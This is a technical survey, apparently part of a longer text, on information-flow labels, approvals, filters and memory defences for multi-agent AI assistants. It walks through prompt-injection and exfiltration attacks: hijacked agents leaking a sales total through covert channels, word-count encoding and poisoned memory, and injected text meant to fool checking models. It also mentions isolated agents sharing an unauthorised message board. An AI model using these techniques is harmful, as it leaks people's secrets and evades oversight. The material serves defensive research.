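The definition sometimes rejects programs that seem harmless. Suppose the bank supplies two sentences, and the assistant returns one if sales met the condition and the other if they didn't. The bank influences neither the decision nor the question. The release still fails the test, because the bank learns the answer if the sentences differ and nothing if they are identical. *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) calls supplying identical sentences an inept attack, meaning one that makes a program reveal less than intended.

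A more practical limitation concerns endorsement, the decision to treat untrusted data as trusted. Once a program has endorsed data, that data may legitimately influence later releases. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) points out that enforcing robust declassification in its original form therefore means prohibiting endorsement. Few assistants could work under such a ban, since even acting on a delivery date from an email requires some endorsement.

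### Microsoft's message-sending policy

Microsoft describes its policy for posting to a Teams channel, outlined earlier, as robust declassification. In simplified notation, the full policy is:

```
1  missing = members(channel) minus permitted_readers(text)
2  if the context is trusted:          allow
3  otherwise, if missing is empty:     allow
4  otherwise, if missing is known:     ask the user
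5  otherwise:                          deny
```

Line 1 finds the channel members who are not yet allowed to read the text. The software gets the member list from Teams at the time of the call, so an agent cannot supply a false one. But the policy doesn't check again later, and someone who joins the channel next week may also be able to read the post.

Line 2 allows the post without checking that list, on the assumption that a release from a trusted context is intentional. Line 3 applies when hostile text may have influenced the agent, and allows the post if everyone in the channel is already permitted to read the text.

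Line 4 shows the user who would gain access. In the original code, it applies when the number of missing readers is at least zero, which is always true if the software could work out the list. Line 5 therefore seems to apply only when the software can't work out the list, for example because it failed to look up the channel's members.

Microsoft also gives an example call in which the agent's context is untrusted and only two people may read the text. Line 3 allows the post if the channel contains only those two people, but if there is a third member, line 4 has the system ask the user.

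Line 2 also lets mistakes through. Suppose the finance manager asks the assistant to post the sales comparison to the finance channel, but the agent that posts to Teams picks the all-staff channel by mistake. If all the data comes from trusted sources, the context is trusted and the policy allows the post without confirmation. Costa and colleagues warn that models make mistakes even when all the data is trusted, and robust declassification protects only against attackers.

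Line 4 has a different weakness. It can lead to a release proposed by an attacker if the user approves it, so in that case the protection depends on her judgement.

For the sales total, the company could change line 2 to allow the post only if `missing` is empty or the manager named that channel in her request. Ordinary code would have to compare the channel with the request. Any other release would then need approval, even in a trusted context.

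### Approvals and fixed formats

An approval is useful only if it covers exactly what leaves the system. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) binds each approval to one complete tool call. If the manager approves the answer to the bank, a hijacked agent cannot use her approval to change the text, write to someone else, or send the message twice. The approval doesn't change any labels, so the next message needs its own approval. Each approver also has a mandate, which might let the manager approve messages to the bank but not to journalists. *Agent libOS* also ties an approval to the version of the source data, so correcting a sales total would cancel the approval of an answer based on the old total.

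According to *Guarded Commits* (2026), when approvals happen in a separate system, as they do at many companies, the orchestrator cannot require approval for every path to an action, and its log may record "approved" without recording what the reviewer saw. The paper proposes storing the decision within the workflow and checking it just before the action takes effect.

People who have to approve many requests stop reading them carefully. Even a careful reviewer would not notice information that an agent had encoded in its choice between two harmless sentences. APPA allows fixed rules or a language model to replace the reviewer, but persuasive text can influence a model.

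A fixed format leaves less to notice. Santos-Grueiro's CXI, which checks authority just before an action, has trusted code issue narrow releases, such as a choice from a short list or a time interval. Each is valid for one destination field, and free-text explanations don't qualify. These formats mainly keep hostile text from gaining authority, but they can still leak secrets. One of CXI's examples is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from data. If an outsider knows that sales were below 100 million euros and that the company rounds to the nearest 100,000, she can calculate the hashes of all 1,000 possible totals and see which one matches.

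Formats can also help with research that depends on the secret. *L3M* (2026) proposes a design, not yet implemented, in which an agent without access to private data lists N options and an agent with access returns only the number of its choice. For example, the company's web research agent could offer 16 further searches on why sales in the industry fell. The agent that has read the sales figures picks one, and the search company sees a query written without knowledge of those figures. The choice still reveals something, and a hostile page might have influenced the options so that each fits a different range of sales, but one choice among 16 can reveal only a limited amount.

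### How much a few answers can reveal

A choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits, however much the agent read before choosing. A choice among 16 options carries at most 4 bits, and twenty such choices carry up to 80 bits, because there are 16²⁰ = 2⁸⁰ possible sequences of choices.

If a secret is equally likely to be any of K values, and the answers an outsider receives can form at most M different sequences, the outsider's chance of guessing the secret is at most M/K. The table compares a four-digit PIN, which has 10,000 possible values, with a random 128-bit key. It assumes the worst case, in which a hijacked agent uses every answer to encode as much of the secret as it can.

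| Answers released | Bits, at most | Chance of guessing the PIN, at most | Chance of guessing the key, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.01% | 1 in 2¹²⁸ |
| One yes-or-no answer | 1 | 0.02% | 1 in 2¹²⁷ |
| One choice among 16 | 4 | 0.16% | 1 in 2¹²⁴ |
| Three choices among 16 | 12 | 41% | 1 in 2¹¹⁶ |
| Four choices among 16 | 16 | 100% | 1 in 2¹¹² |
| Twenty choices among 16 | 80 | 100% | 1 in 2⁴⁸ |

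Four choices are enough to reveal the PIN. After twenty, the key still has about 280 trillion possible values, but an attacker who can test a billion per second on her own computers could try them all in little more than three days. With a 256-bit key, 176 bits would remain unknown, which is far too many to search. A company should never let an agent read a key at all, but the calculation shows that whether a limit is safe depends on the size of the secret.

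A system that limits each answer therefore also needs to limit the number of answers. The labels in FIDES record an answer's type but don't count answers. Combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so a policy that accepts one such answer may accept twenty in separate calls. The software needs to keep a running total for each secret across all agents and sessions, and it should combine the totals of recipients who might share what they learn. Xu and colleagues' system can keep such a total, but it adds up estimated risks, so the total is only as accurate as the estimates.

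*Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes a system in which a local model reads private text, a cloud model helps with the answer, and a ledger records how much each answer reveals, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). In the test, the private text contained a six-digit code, and the questions were designed to extract it. Without a disclosure budget, the system printed the code for 46 of 48 questions. With a budget of 4 or 16 nats, it never printed the code when using one of its two methods of combining the models.

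The guarantees are weaker than these results suggest. A six-digit code contains 13.8 nats, so a budget of 16 nats guarantees nothing. A budget of 4 limits the chance of guessing the code to 34 percent, although the table's method would give about 0.005 percent. The higher figure comes from applying Fano's inequality to a limit on the average amount of information ((4 + ln 2)/13.8 = 0.34). A system could stay within that limit by revealing the whole code in a quarter of its runs and nothing in the rest, which averages 3.5 nats. A fixed number of possible answers rules this out. A budget of 4 would also affect most answers, since the median answer used 10 nats.

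Counting bits doesn't measure how valuable each bit is. For example, whether sales reached 40 million is a single bit, but it could be all a share trader needs.

### Leaks outside the labelled text

A label describes data, but an outsider can also learn from what the agents do, such as how long they wait before sending a message. A covert channel is a route like this that nobody designed for communication. *AgenticOS* (2026) lists several covert channels that remain even when a system blocks ordinary leaks, and it doesn't claim to eliminate them. The table includes these and some related routes.

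| What the outsider observes | In the company assistant | What reduces the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Which tool an agent calls | It uses a debt adviser's service only after a bad quarter | Fix the sequence of calls before reading the total |
| Whether a call happens | The bank gets a message only if sales were good | Send a message either way |
| Timing | The assistant takes longer over bad results | Send messages at fixed times |
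| Length | The commentary is longer after a bad quarter | Pad messages to a fixed size |
| Errors | An outside form reports a failure only when a policy blocked part of the reply | Give outsiders the same response in every case |
| Link requests | The director's mail program loads an image from an address that contains the total | Remove outside links, or treat them as public messages |
| Wording | The agent writes "solid" after one result and "strong" after another | Use a template |

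The same arithmetic applies to these routes. If an outsider can distinguish 16 different delays, each message can carry 4 bits through its timing alone. An agent that may open only 16 approved pages can reveal up to 80 bits to whoever runs them by choosing which page to open on each of 20 visits. AgenticOS therefore also limits how often agents can communicate. Sending messages at fixed times makes the assistant slower, and templates make its replies less useful, so a company might use these measures only for tasks that involve its most sensitive data.

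Some of these are implicit flows, in which a secret affects a decision and an outsider sees the result. Labeling the whole context window prevents many of them, because the label blocks public calls once an agent has read the secret. They return when a system relaxes that label to get more work done, or when it ignores how secrets affect decisions, as the formal guarantee in FIDES does.

Other leaks go undetected because the software monitors the wrong channels. *Silent Egress* (2026) measured leaks in network traffic and found that checks on an agent's written answers miss data in its tools' requests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had shared an unauthorised message board.

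A check can also come too early. Kravchenko and colleagues give the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in a single call. The agent has read nothing confidential before the call, so a check on its current label allows the call, and the label changes only after the email has been sent. APPA instead uses a description of the tool to calculate the label that the call would produce, and checks that label before the call runs. It also checks the result's actual label afterward in case the description was wrong, but the email may already have been sent by then.

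### What a proof about agents covers

Garby and colleagues proved a theorem that rules out some of these leaks for every program written in their language, the LLMbda calculus. These programs can send a message to a model, receive a reply, clear the conversation or make a temporary copy of it, and run code that the model has written. Every value and conversation has a label, and when a program makes a decision based on a secret, the secret's label passes to the steps that depend on that decision.

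Suppose a program tells the web research agent to look for restructuring consultants if sales are below 40 million. The agent's conversation is public but the decision is secret, so the interpreter stops the program before the message is added. Otherwise, the program continues normally. An outsider who can see whether the program finished learns one bit, namely whether sales are below 40 million. The theorem permits this leak. Computer scientists call such a guarantee termination-insensitive.

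The theorem also has to deal with the randomness of language models. Take two starting points that differ only in data the observer may not see. Let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities that the observer sees result q from the first and the second. Each set of probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish. The theorem states that there is a third set ω, also adding up to at most 1, such that

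μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every result q.

For example, a program might print "done" with probability 0.6 when sales are 41.7 million and 0.9 when they are 38.2 million, and otherwise get stuck. The theorem allows this, because ω can give "done" a probability of 0.9. It rules out a program that prints "good" with probability 0.7 in the first case and "bad" with probability 0.7 in the second, because the probabilities in ω would have to add up to at least 1.4. If every run finishes, μ and ν must be identical.

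A leak of one bit per run adds up if an agent can keep trying, as in CaMeL's retry loop. Garby and colleagues' agent therefore runs its loop inside the language. It tests its code on made-up data and uses the real data only after the code works.

The theorem doesn't assume that the model is honest. It covers code written by a hijacked model, as long as the code runs inside the interpreter. It does assume the following:

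- The developer has labelled each source correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools.
- The tools and data are part of the program, which is a simplification that Garby and colleagues acknowledge.
- The observer sees only the final result and conversation, so the theorem says nothing about timing.

The main way to relax the rules is the `endorse` command, which marks untrusted data as trusted. In one example, a separate model sorts an email into a category, and the program endorses the category and uses it as the subject of a reply. If the program accepts only n fixed categories, the sender can influence the subject by at most log₂ n bits. Garby and colleagues prove that no use of `endorse` can weaken the protection of secrets. The command has no effect when untrusted data has influenced the decision to use it.

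Answering the bank would need the opposite command, which weakens the confidentiality label. The same proof covers that case with the two kinds of label swapped, but it then guarantees only that untrusted data cannot pass as trusted. Whether the sales total stays secret depends on the company's release rule.

A program with both commands needs care. Suppose it endorses the category "loan query" on an incoming email, then releases the answer about sales because the category is trusted. An attacker who can get an email into that category can cause the release, even though each step passes its own check. Garby and colleagues describe a version of `endorse` that permanently marks the data. They use the mark to stop a program from endorsing the same data twice, but a release check could also look for it and block any release decision that depends on endorsed data.

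## Guarding messages between agents whose workings cannot be seen

Labels and policies work only in software the company controls. Suppose it hires a supplier whose agent writes a commentary to go with the quarterly comparison. The company can see the messages the two systems exchange, but not the supplier's prompts, subagents or logs, and it may not know which firm hosts the supplier's model.

The supplier's commentary agent needs the sales total, so the company has to send it. After that, the company depends on the supplier to keep the figure secret. The company can attach a label to the message, but the supplier's software may ignore it. A contract that forbids forwarding lets the company sue after a leak but doesn't prevent one. If the supplier has a 5 percent chance of leaking the figure before publication day, the overall risk of a leak is at least 5 percent, whatever the company does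 internally.

The company therefore has to decide whether to share the data before it sends the message. The earlier rule still applies, so every recipient must be a permitted reader. But the recipients now include anyone the supplier's agent might pass the data to, and the company can't list them. In practice, it has to treat the supplier as a single reader and decide which secrets to trust it with.

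### False labels on replies

An outside tool can attach labels to its replies, as in the MCP prototypes, and a malicious tool can attach false ones. The most dangerous is a false "trusted" label. Suppose an attacker runs the currency converter and returns an exchange rate along with an instruction to post the quarterly figures to a Teams channel that includes outsiders, and labels the reply "trusted". If the company's software accepts the label, the agent's context remains trusted. Microsoft's example policy for Teams allows any post from a trusted context, so it would not stop an agent that obeyed the instruction.

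A false "public" label does less damage and doesn't change the labels on other data in the context. If the supplier's commentary comes back marked as public, another agent may put parts of it into a web search, which could reveal the total to the search company. The supplier gains nothing, since it already has the total. An honest supplier with careless software could cause the same leak.

A tool can also mark its reply as readable by nobody. This reveals no secret, but it can block every later message from an agent that reads the reply.

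Trusted code at the boundary should therefore assign the label itself:

ℓ(reply) = ℓ(source) ⊔ ℓ(everything sent to the source)

Here ℓ(source) is a label the company chose for that connection, and ⊔ is the join. For an outside agent, the integrity part of ℓ(source) is "untrusted". The second term covers the case where the reply repeats something the company sent. The code can also join the tool's own label to the result. This preserves an accurate warning that the reply contains confidential customer data, while a false "trusted" or "public" label has no effect because a join never removes a restriction.

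The code has to identify a message's sender by the connection, since the sender can put any name in the message itself. A digital signature shows which supplier sent a message, but a hijacked agent's messages also have valid signatures.

If the supplier's agent might remember earlier sessions, "everything sent" includes what the company sent in those sessions. Once the company has sent the total, every later reply from that supplier gets the total's restrictions, which is label creep at the boundary. The company could open a second account for public work, but it would have to trust the supplier's claim that the two accounts share no data.

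We can assume very little about what a reply contains, but code at the boundary can sometimes check its form. An exchange rate should be a number in a plausible range, and even a wrong number can't contain an instruction. Code can't check a commentary this way, so the safest course is to send it to the director as plain text without passing it through an agent that can call tools.

### Maris and its checks on each route

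Checks at the boundary need a point in the software that every message passes through. Cui, Li and colleagues (2025) added such points to the AutoGen and LangGraph frameworks in *Safeguard-by-Development*. Their system, Maris, has reference monitors for five kinds of traffic: messages from one agent to another, messages to a whole group, and exchanges with language models, tools and users.

The developer writes a list of rules called a manifest. Each rule gives a source, a destination, the data that may not pass, and what to do if it appears. A rule for the supplier could look like this in simplified notation:

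```
from: any agent    to: commentary_agent
forbidden: wages, customer names    action: mask
```

When a message takes a route that the manifest covers, a language model without tools checks it for forbidden content, including reworded content. If it finds any, Maris blocks the message, replaces the forbidden items with placeholders, or issues a warning and lets the message through. The model runs locally, so the check doesn't send the data to another company.

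Cui and colleagues assume that the attacker may control an agent, a tool, a user account or the service that hosts a model. In the passive version of each attack, the compromised part only records what it receives. In the active version, it also requests data, using four standard prompt injections from AgentDojo. The table combines results from both versions, except for the supply chain system, where the team tested only the active one.

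| System | Compromised part | Successful attacks without Maris | With Maris | Tasks completed with Maris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital messages to patients | Planning agent or message-writing tool | 90–96% | 0% | 100% |
| Supply chain advice | User | 81% | 0% | 100% |
| Travel booking | Hotel agent, flight agent or an outside model | 95–100% | 0% | 96–100% |

(For the supply chain system, the paper's text gives 88 percent where its table has 81.)

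AutoGen's group chat sends each message to every agent, so the hospital's planning agent received patient data in at least 90 percent of queries just by being in the chat. Injections made little difference. The supply chain system sent messages along fixed routes, and its code-checking agent never received the confidential database details. A builder can therefore remove much of the exposure by avoiding a shared chat, even without adding a filter.

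The zeros come from small tests, such as 50 queries for the hospital system, so they don't rule out a leak rate of several percent.

The manifest is another weak point, because a message passes unchecked if no rule covers its route. Cui and colleagues' own manifest for the hospital system has such a gap. It keeps patients' gender out of the outreach agent's messages to two other agents but not those to the planning agent, which was the compromised one. Maris includes a program that finds conflicting and redundant rules, but it can't detect rules that a developer forgot. A builder should block unlisted routes by default. Rules that apply to any source, like the one above, also cover agents added later.

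Adding Maris required changes to only 10 to 15 lines of each system's code, plus the manifest. It added 2.5 seconds per query to the supply chain system, 41 to the hospital system and 81 to the travel system. The last two slowed down more mostly because they check many more messages. A builder could keep Maris's monitors and replace the model's judgement with a label check, which would be faster and wouldn't depend on the wording of a message.

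### Limiting which agent may act next

A monitor that looks for forbidden data may miss a message that hijacks the next agent. Some defences, such as LlamaFirewall, therefore have a language model judge whether each message between agents relates to the user's goal and is likely to further it. *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) showed that attacks can get past such checks even when an advanced model performs them.

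Jha and colleagues blame fragile definitions of what fits the task and the checker's incomplete view of the run. The company assistant example illustrates both problems. The manager's task requires the sales total, so a request for it looks appropriate even if a hostile web page prompted it. They also argue that safety and usefulness fundamentally conflict in multi-agent systems. A checker strict enough to stop every unexpected request would also stop agents from responding to what they find.

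ControlValve, a defence for multi-agent systems, draws on control-flow integrity, which protects ordinary programs. An attacker who exploits a memory error can make a program run pieces of its own code in a harmful order. *Control-Flow Integrity* (2016) explains that the protection builds a graph of the legitimate jumps between pieces of code, then restricts the running program to those jumps. ControlValve generates a comparable graph for agents and makes every run follow it. It also generates contextual rules for each call to an agent, without needing task-specific examples.

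For the manager's request, the permitted order could be:

orchestrator → web research agent → orchestrator → database agent → orchestrator → mail agent

In Trail of Bits' demonstration, a web page caused a web agent to pass code to a code agent. A graph like this one would stop that attack, because the task doesn't need a code agent. The graph has to record the order of calls across the whole run. If it listed only which pairs of agents may talk, an orchestrator that may call every agent could still call them in any order.

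A strict order still allows some attacks. A planted line that changes only the recipient of the mail follows the permitted path, so a contextual rule would have to let the mail agent write only to the finance director. If the task also includes a message to the bank, the company still needs labels to keep the total out of that message. The graph and the rules must be set before any agent reads hostile text, or an attacker might influence them.

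A company that uses an outside agent can control when its own software calls the supplier and what the software does with the reply, but it cannot control which other agents the supplier calls, because those calls don't pass through the company's software.

### RECONS and the choice of what to remove

When an agent has to write free text to a recipient who may not know everything the agent knows, the last available check is a filter on the text. The simplest kind, blanket redaction, removes every sensitive item it finds, even if the recipient needs it. Ogundoyin and Ikram, whose topology measurements appeared earlier, built a filter called RECONS that takes the recipient into account. It has three steps:

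1. **Detect.** Pattern matching and name recognition look for items such as account numbers and addresses. A language model looks for sensitive facts in prose, such as a pending lawsuit.
2. **Decide.** Fixed rules determine whether this recipient may have this item. If the system can't tell who the recipient is, the rules consider only the type of item.
3. **Transform.** An authorised item passes unchanged. RECONS replaces an unauthorised account number with an encrypted one in the same format, which someone with the key can reverse. It replaces a name with a pseudonym, and a model rewrites sensitive prose. If three rewrites fail a check, RECONS removes the passage.

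For the commentary agent, RECONS could let the sales total through and replace the names of customers.

Ogundoyin and Ikram tested the filter on 405 scenarios that they had not used to develop it. The scenarios contained 34,884 appearances of protected items. In the table, residual disclosure is the share of unauthorised items that remained readable to someone who should not have had them. Presidio is an open-source tool that finds and redacts personal data.

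| Filter | Residual disclosure | Authorised disclosures kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | – |
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

(The paper gives 0 percent for authorised disclosures kept without a filter. This doesn't fit its own definition, since a system without a filter removes nothing.)

RECONS discloses slightly more than blanket redaction, but agents still receive the data they need. The evidence for this advantage is thin, because only 303 items were authorised and the difference arose in just 10 of the 405 scenarios. A simpler version with one fixed list of permitted fields for all recipients kept all the authorised items and had a residual disclosure of 29.81 percent. Most of the gain over blanket redaction therefore came from having a list of exceptions. Considering the recipient lowered disclosure by only 0.56 percentage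 points, though it could matter more in a system where agents have very different permissions.

Missed detections accounted for 95.5 percent of the remaining disclosures, and no rule about recipients can protect an item that the filter never found. The filter left 17.6 percent of names, addresses and similar values readable, compared with 23.3 percent of formatted items such as account numbers and 55.7 percent of facts whose sensitivity depends on context, such as a diagnosis or a legal strategy. Tool inputs were the worst channel, at 43.9 percent, which is a particular problem at the boundary because outside tools receive those inputs.

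Ogundoyin and Ikram also tried a stricter rule that considered where a recipient could forward an item. In a development test, this rule would have altered 14 of 17 authorised items because a path to an unauthorised agent existed, even if nobody used it. They left the rule out and suggested looking for evidence of actual forwarding instead. A company can do that among its own agents, but it can't see what a supplier's agent forwards.

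### PRISM and intervention while the model writes

RECONS checks an agent's text after the model has written it. PRISM, a system by Tapwal and colleagues, instead checks each token as the model generates it, looking for passwords, access keys and other credentials. When a model copies a password, one token has nearly all the probability at each step, whereas in ordinary writing many words could come next. PRISM relies on this difference to detect credentials.

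Entropy, written H, measures this uncertainty. If a model with V possible tokens gives the correct next one a probability of at least q, where q is greater than 1/V, then

H ≤ h(q) + (1 − q) log(V − 1),

where h(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q). With 32,000 possible tokens and q = 0.9, the entropy is at most about 13 percent of its maximum. (The paper gives 15 percent, but its formula yields 13.) Reliable copying therefore requires low entropy.

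Low entropy does not prove the model is copying a secret, because a model is also nearly certain of the next word in a familiar phrase. In Tapwal and colleagues' training tasks, average entropy was 9 percent of the maximum for outputs that leaked and 18 percent for clean ones. The standard deviation was 14 percentage points in both groups, so their entropy values overlapped heavily.

PRISM therefore combines entropy with other signals, such as whether the text looks like an access key, for a total of 16. It multiplies each signal by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a risk score between 0 and 1. The score determines what happens to the next token:

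| Risk score | Action |
|---|---|
| Below 0.30 | The token passes |
| 0.30 to 0.60 | A placeholder replaces the token |
| 0.60 or above | The model's output stops |

Tapwal and colleagues tested PRISM with four small open models that shared one growing conversation and had access to 40 invented credentials. Without a filter, the final output contained a credential in 71.2 percent of 2,000 tasks. The best alternative, a model trained to mark sensitive passages, reduced this to 15.0 percent, and PRISM to 0.0 percent. PRISM's calculations took about 5.5 milliseconds per task, while Maris needs seconds for each message.

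Some of the paper's figures contradict one another. It reports that 89.3 percent of outputs passed through PRISM unchanged, but also that 67.9 percent had a risk score high enough to be stopped. These can't both be true, because a stopped output doesn't pass through unchanged. The paper also reports that the monitor reacted in 71.2 percent of the tasks that would have leaked, and that a second check on the finished text caught nothing more. This doesn't explain why the other 28.8 percent didn't leak. The idea is plausible, but someone should repeat the test before builders rely on the reported result of zero leaks.

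The full version of PRISM also needs the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible next tokens. A company has these for models it runs itself, but a supplier's agent sends only text, so the company can use the full version only on its own agents, before they write to the supplier. With text-based signals alone, 1.4 percent of tasks still leaked in a test of 200. PRISM is also better suited to long random keys than to the sales total. "41.7" consists of only a few tokens and looks like any other number, so an agent may write the whole figure before the risk score rises.

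### When the attacker rewords or encodes the secret

None of these three tests included an attacker who adapted to the filter. The Maris test used four fixed injection templates. In the RECONS test, the recipients only read what reached them. The PRISM test used 13 kinds of hostile request, one involving encoded leaks, but counted a leak only if the credential appeared in plain text. Tapwal and colleagues leave encoded, disguised and fragmented secrets to future work.

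The RECONS results suggest that an attacker could get secrets past the filter by rewording them. More than half of the context-dependent facts got through even when nobody was trying to hide them. The filter usually finds account numbers, but a hijacked agent could describe one in words, which the filter finds less often. The 23.3 percent figure for formatted items therefore doesn't show how many an attacker could extract.

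Encoding is harder still to detect. In units of 100,000 euros, the sales total is 417. A hijacked agent could send the supplier this message:

*The quarter went well. Thanks. We will send the full accounts soon.*

The sentences have four, one and seven words. A checking model that looks for sales figures would find none, but an attacker who knows the code can read the total. Models sometimes miscount words, but an agent that can run programs could use one to count them.

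Tapwal and colleagues argue that to avoid low entropy, an attacker has to copy the secret less reliably and so needs a much longer text. They add that an attacker who makes the model write something else has not obtained the secret. But the message above conveys the total in twelve words without copying it, so their argument holds only if the attacker needs the secret's exact characters.

An attacker can also try repeatedly. A filter that catches each attempt with 99 percent probability has a 63 percent chance of missing at least one of 100 independent attempts.

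Maris's checking model reads the whole message, so an attacker who wrote part of it can include text meant to make the model report that the message is safe. As with FlowSeal's checking model, one wrong answer is enough to release a secret.

Maris also opens a covert channel, because the recipient of a blocked message gets a notice that it contained restricted data. A hijacked agent could include the total in a message to the supplier only if sales were above 40 million euros, and the supplier would learn the answer from whether a notice arrived.

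Pseudonyms have a similar weakness, since RECONS gives each name the same pseudonym until the key changes. An attacker who gets an agent to mention a certain customer can learn that customer's pseudonym and recognise it in later messages. Using a new key for each recipient and task would limit this.

Filters still help against ordinary oversharing and crude attacks that ask for the data in plain form. The company needs a label check at the boundary to guard against a hijacked agent that has the total in its context window. The twelve-word message has the same label as the rest of that agent's output, so the software can block it without understanding the code. If the supplier is allowed to know the total, the check lets the message through, and the company has to rely on the supplier to keep the secret.

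## Protecting stored secrets and recovering after a compromise

Labels and filters act on data as it moves, but agents also store much of what they read. The company assistant keeps a note for next quarter and a log, and it may also save summaries of long conversations and cache recent tool results for reuse. The sales total may remain in any of these for months after the task ends.

A stored copy is dangerous for as long as it exists and its contents are still secret. Suppose a company keeps a log for 90 days, and the log has a 0.02 percent chance of leaking each day. If the log contains a password that never changes, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.9998⁹⁰, or 1.8 percent. If it instead contains a sales total that becomes public after 20 days, the chance of a leak while the total is still secret is 0.4 percent.

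### An instruction that waits in memory

Stored text can also carry an attack from one session into another. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways that content enters long-term memory. An agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something, follow a standing rule to save useful information, summarise a conversation that has become too long, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. The prompts that produce summaries usually don't distinguish trusted from untrusted sources, so an attacker can get a claim into a summary by repeating it on several pages. Stored entries also tend to lack provenance, a record of where they came from, and the agent later treats them as reliable.

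In the company assistant, a delayed leak could happen like this:

| Session | What happens | Access to the sales total |
|---|---|---|
| July | The web research agent reads a page claiming that quarterly comparisons must also go to an "audit archive" at a certain address. The session summary saves this as a company rule. | None |
| August | The manager asks for a checklist for the next comparison. The orchestrator reads the summary and includes the archive in the checklist. | None |
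| October | The manager asks for the comparison. The orchestrator follows the checklist, and the mail agent writes to the director and the archive. | Yes |

Examining the October session would not reveal the hostile page, and the director receives the correct comparison. In a similar example from *MemHarmBench* (2026), an agent completes an expense summary but changes the recipient to another company.

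This route also weakens Meta's Rule of Two, described earlier, which lets an agent regain a dangerous capability by starting a new session with an empty context window. A session that loads old notes doesn't start empty. The October leak would still be stopped by either of two other defences: the mailer could accept only the director's address, or the memory store could save the July summary with its "untrusted" label, so that a policy can stop the summary from determining the recipient.

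Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how often such stored instructions take effect in *MemoryDojo*. They added one hostile passage to a tool result in the first session, then gave the agent ordinary tasks in later sessions. The table shows results for GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems. For the last column, a second model rewrote the passage to suit each memory system.

| Memory system | Runs that stored the passage | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later sessions in which the attack succeeded | Same, with the rewritten passage |
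|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

Four of the systems nearly always stored the passage, so most of the difference between them arose after storage. Graphiti, for example, stores whole episodes but returns short facts extracted from them, which can omit the hostile text. In a separate test that began by filling the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, attacks succeeded in at most 5.3 percent of later sessions. Even so, 45 percent of runs with Memora had at least one success. The attacks had various goals, so these figures don't measure how often secrets leaked.

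### SPA and results that keep their labels

SPA, a system from August 2026, extends the plan-first design to stored results. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe how it handles each request:

1. A planning model writes a complete plan before any tool runs.
2. Ordinary code works out the label of every value in the plan. It rejects the plan if a tool would receive data that is too confidential or not trustworthy enough.
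3. An interpreter carries out the plan exactly. If a check or a tool fails, the request ends, and the planner gets no second attempt.
4. The system stores each result in three parts: the value, its label, and a description of what it is and which request produced it.

For the next request, the planner receives only the descriptions. Its plan can include a step that retrieves a value, which keeps its original label.

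In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. The invoice contains a hostile instruction and an attacker's account number. The planner never reads the instruction, so the instruction cannot change Tuesday's plan. The account number is untrusted, so the label check can stop the payment. But the check would also stop payment of a genuine invoice unless trusted code first confirmed the account number.

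The check uses labels, not values, so a rejected plan doesn't reveal whether sales were good, whereas a block in RTBAS could. A tool that fails halfway through a plan might still reveal something. The planner also receives records of earlier requests, so SPA doesn't hide a figure the manager typed into one of them.

Girrens and Wang built AgentDojo-MQ to test reuse across requests. It splits each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five successive requests. They used GPT-5.4-nano, and the completion rates below are for runs without attacks.

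| Version of SPA | Attacks, AgentDojo | Tasks completed, AgentDojo | Attacks, AgentDojo-MQ | Tasks completed, AgentDojo-MQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With label checks | 0.0% | 29.0% | 0.2% | 35.3% |
| Without label checks | 0.4% | 53.0% | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| Without label checks, planner reads stored values | – | – | 0.6% | 65.9% |

The version in the last row lacks the protection against delayed attacks, yet almost no attacks succeeded. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the benchmark's attack tests this danger only weakly. The low success rates therefore support planning before any tool runs, but they are little evidence about poisoned memory. In two of the runs counted as successful attacks on the version with label checks, SPA had rejected the plan.

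The test is more informative about how much the defenses reduce task completion. Hiding stored values from the planner lowered completion by only 3.4 percentage points, while the label checks lowered it by another 27. Most rejections happened because an untrusted result would have gone to a tool that required trusted data. A company concerned mainly with secrets might therefore hide stored values and enforce confidentiality labels strictly, but let a person approve some uses of untrusted data.

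### Distance between agents

In some systems, agents talk for several rounds, and each keeps its own notes between rounds. A hijacked agent can then try to get a secret from an agent that has it. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Topology Matters* with a framework called MAMA. They gave one agent a document with invented personal data and had another try to extract the data by presenting its questions as part of a shared task. The remaining agents cooperated normally.

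The team connected four, five or six agents in six patterns and ran up to ten rounds. The test data contained 104 personal items. An item counted as leaked if it appeared in the attacker's final message or a judging model could infer it from that message.

Four agents running on Llama-3.1-70B leaked 29.65 percent of items when every agent could message every other, and 17.47 percent when they formed a tree. Distance made a larger difference, as the next table shows for six agents in a line with the secret at one end.

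| Steps from the secret to the attacker | Items leaked |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21.80% |
| 2 | 13.46% |
| 3 | 6.41% |
| 4 | 3.53% |
| 5 | 1.28% |

Most leaks happened within the first three or four rounds, so ending conversations after five rounds would prevent few of them. Times and places leaked most often, and identifiers such as social security numbers hardly ever did.

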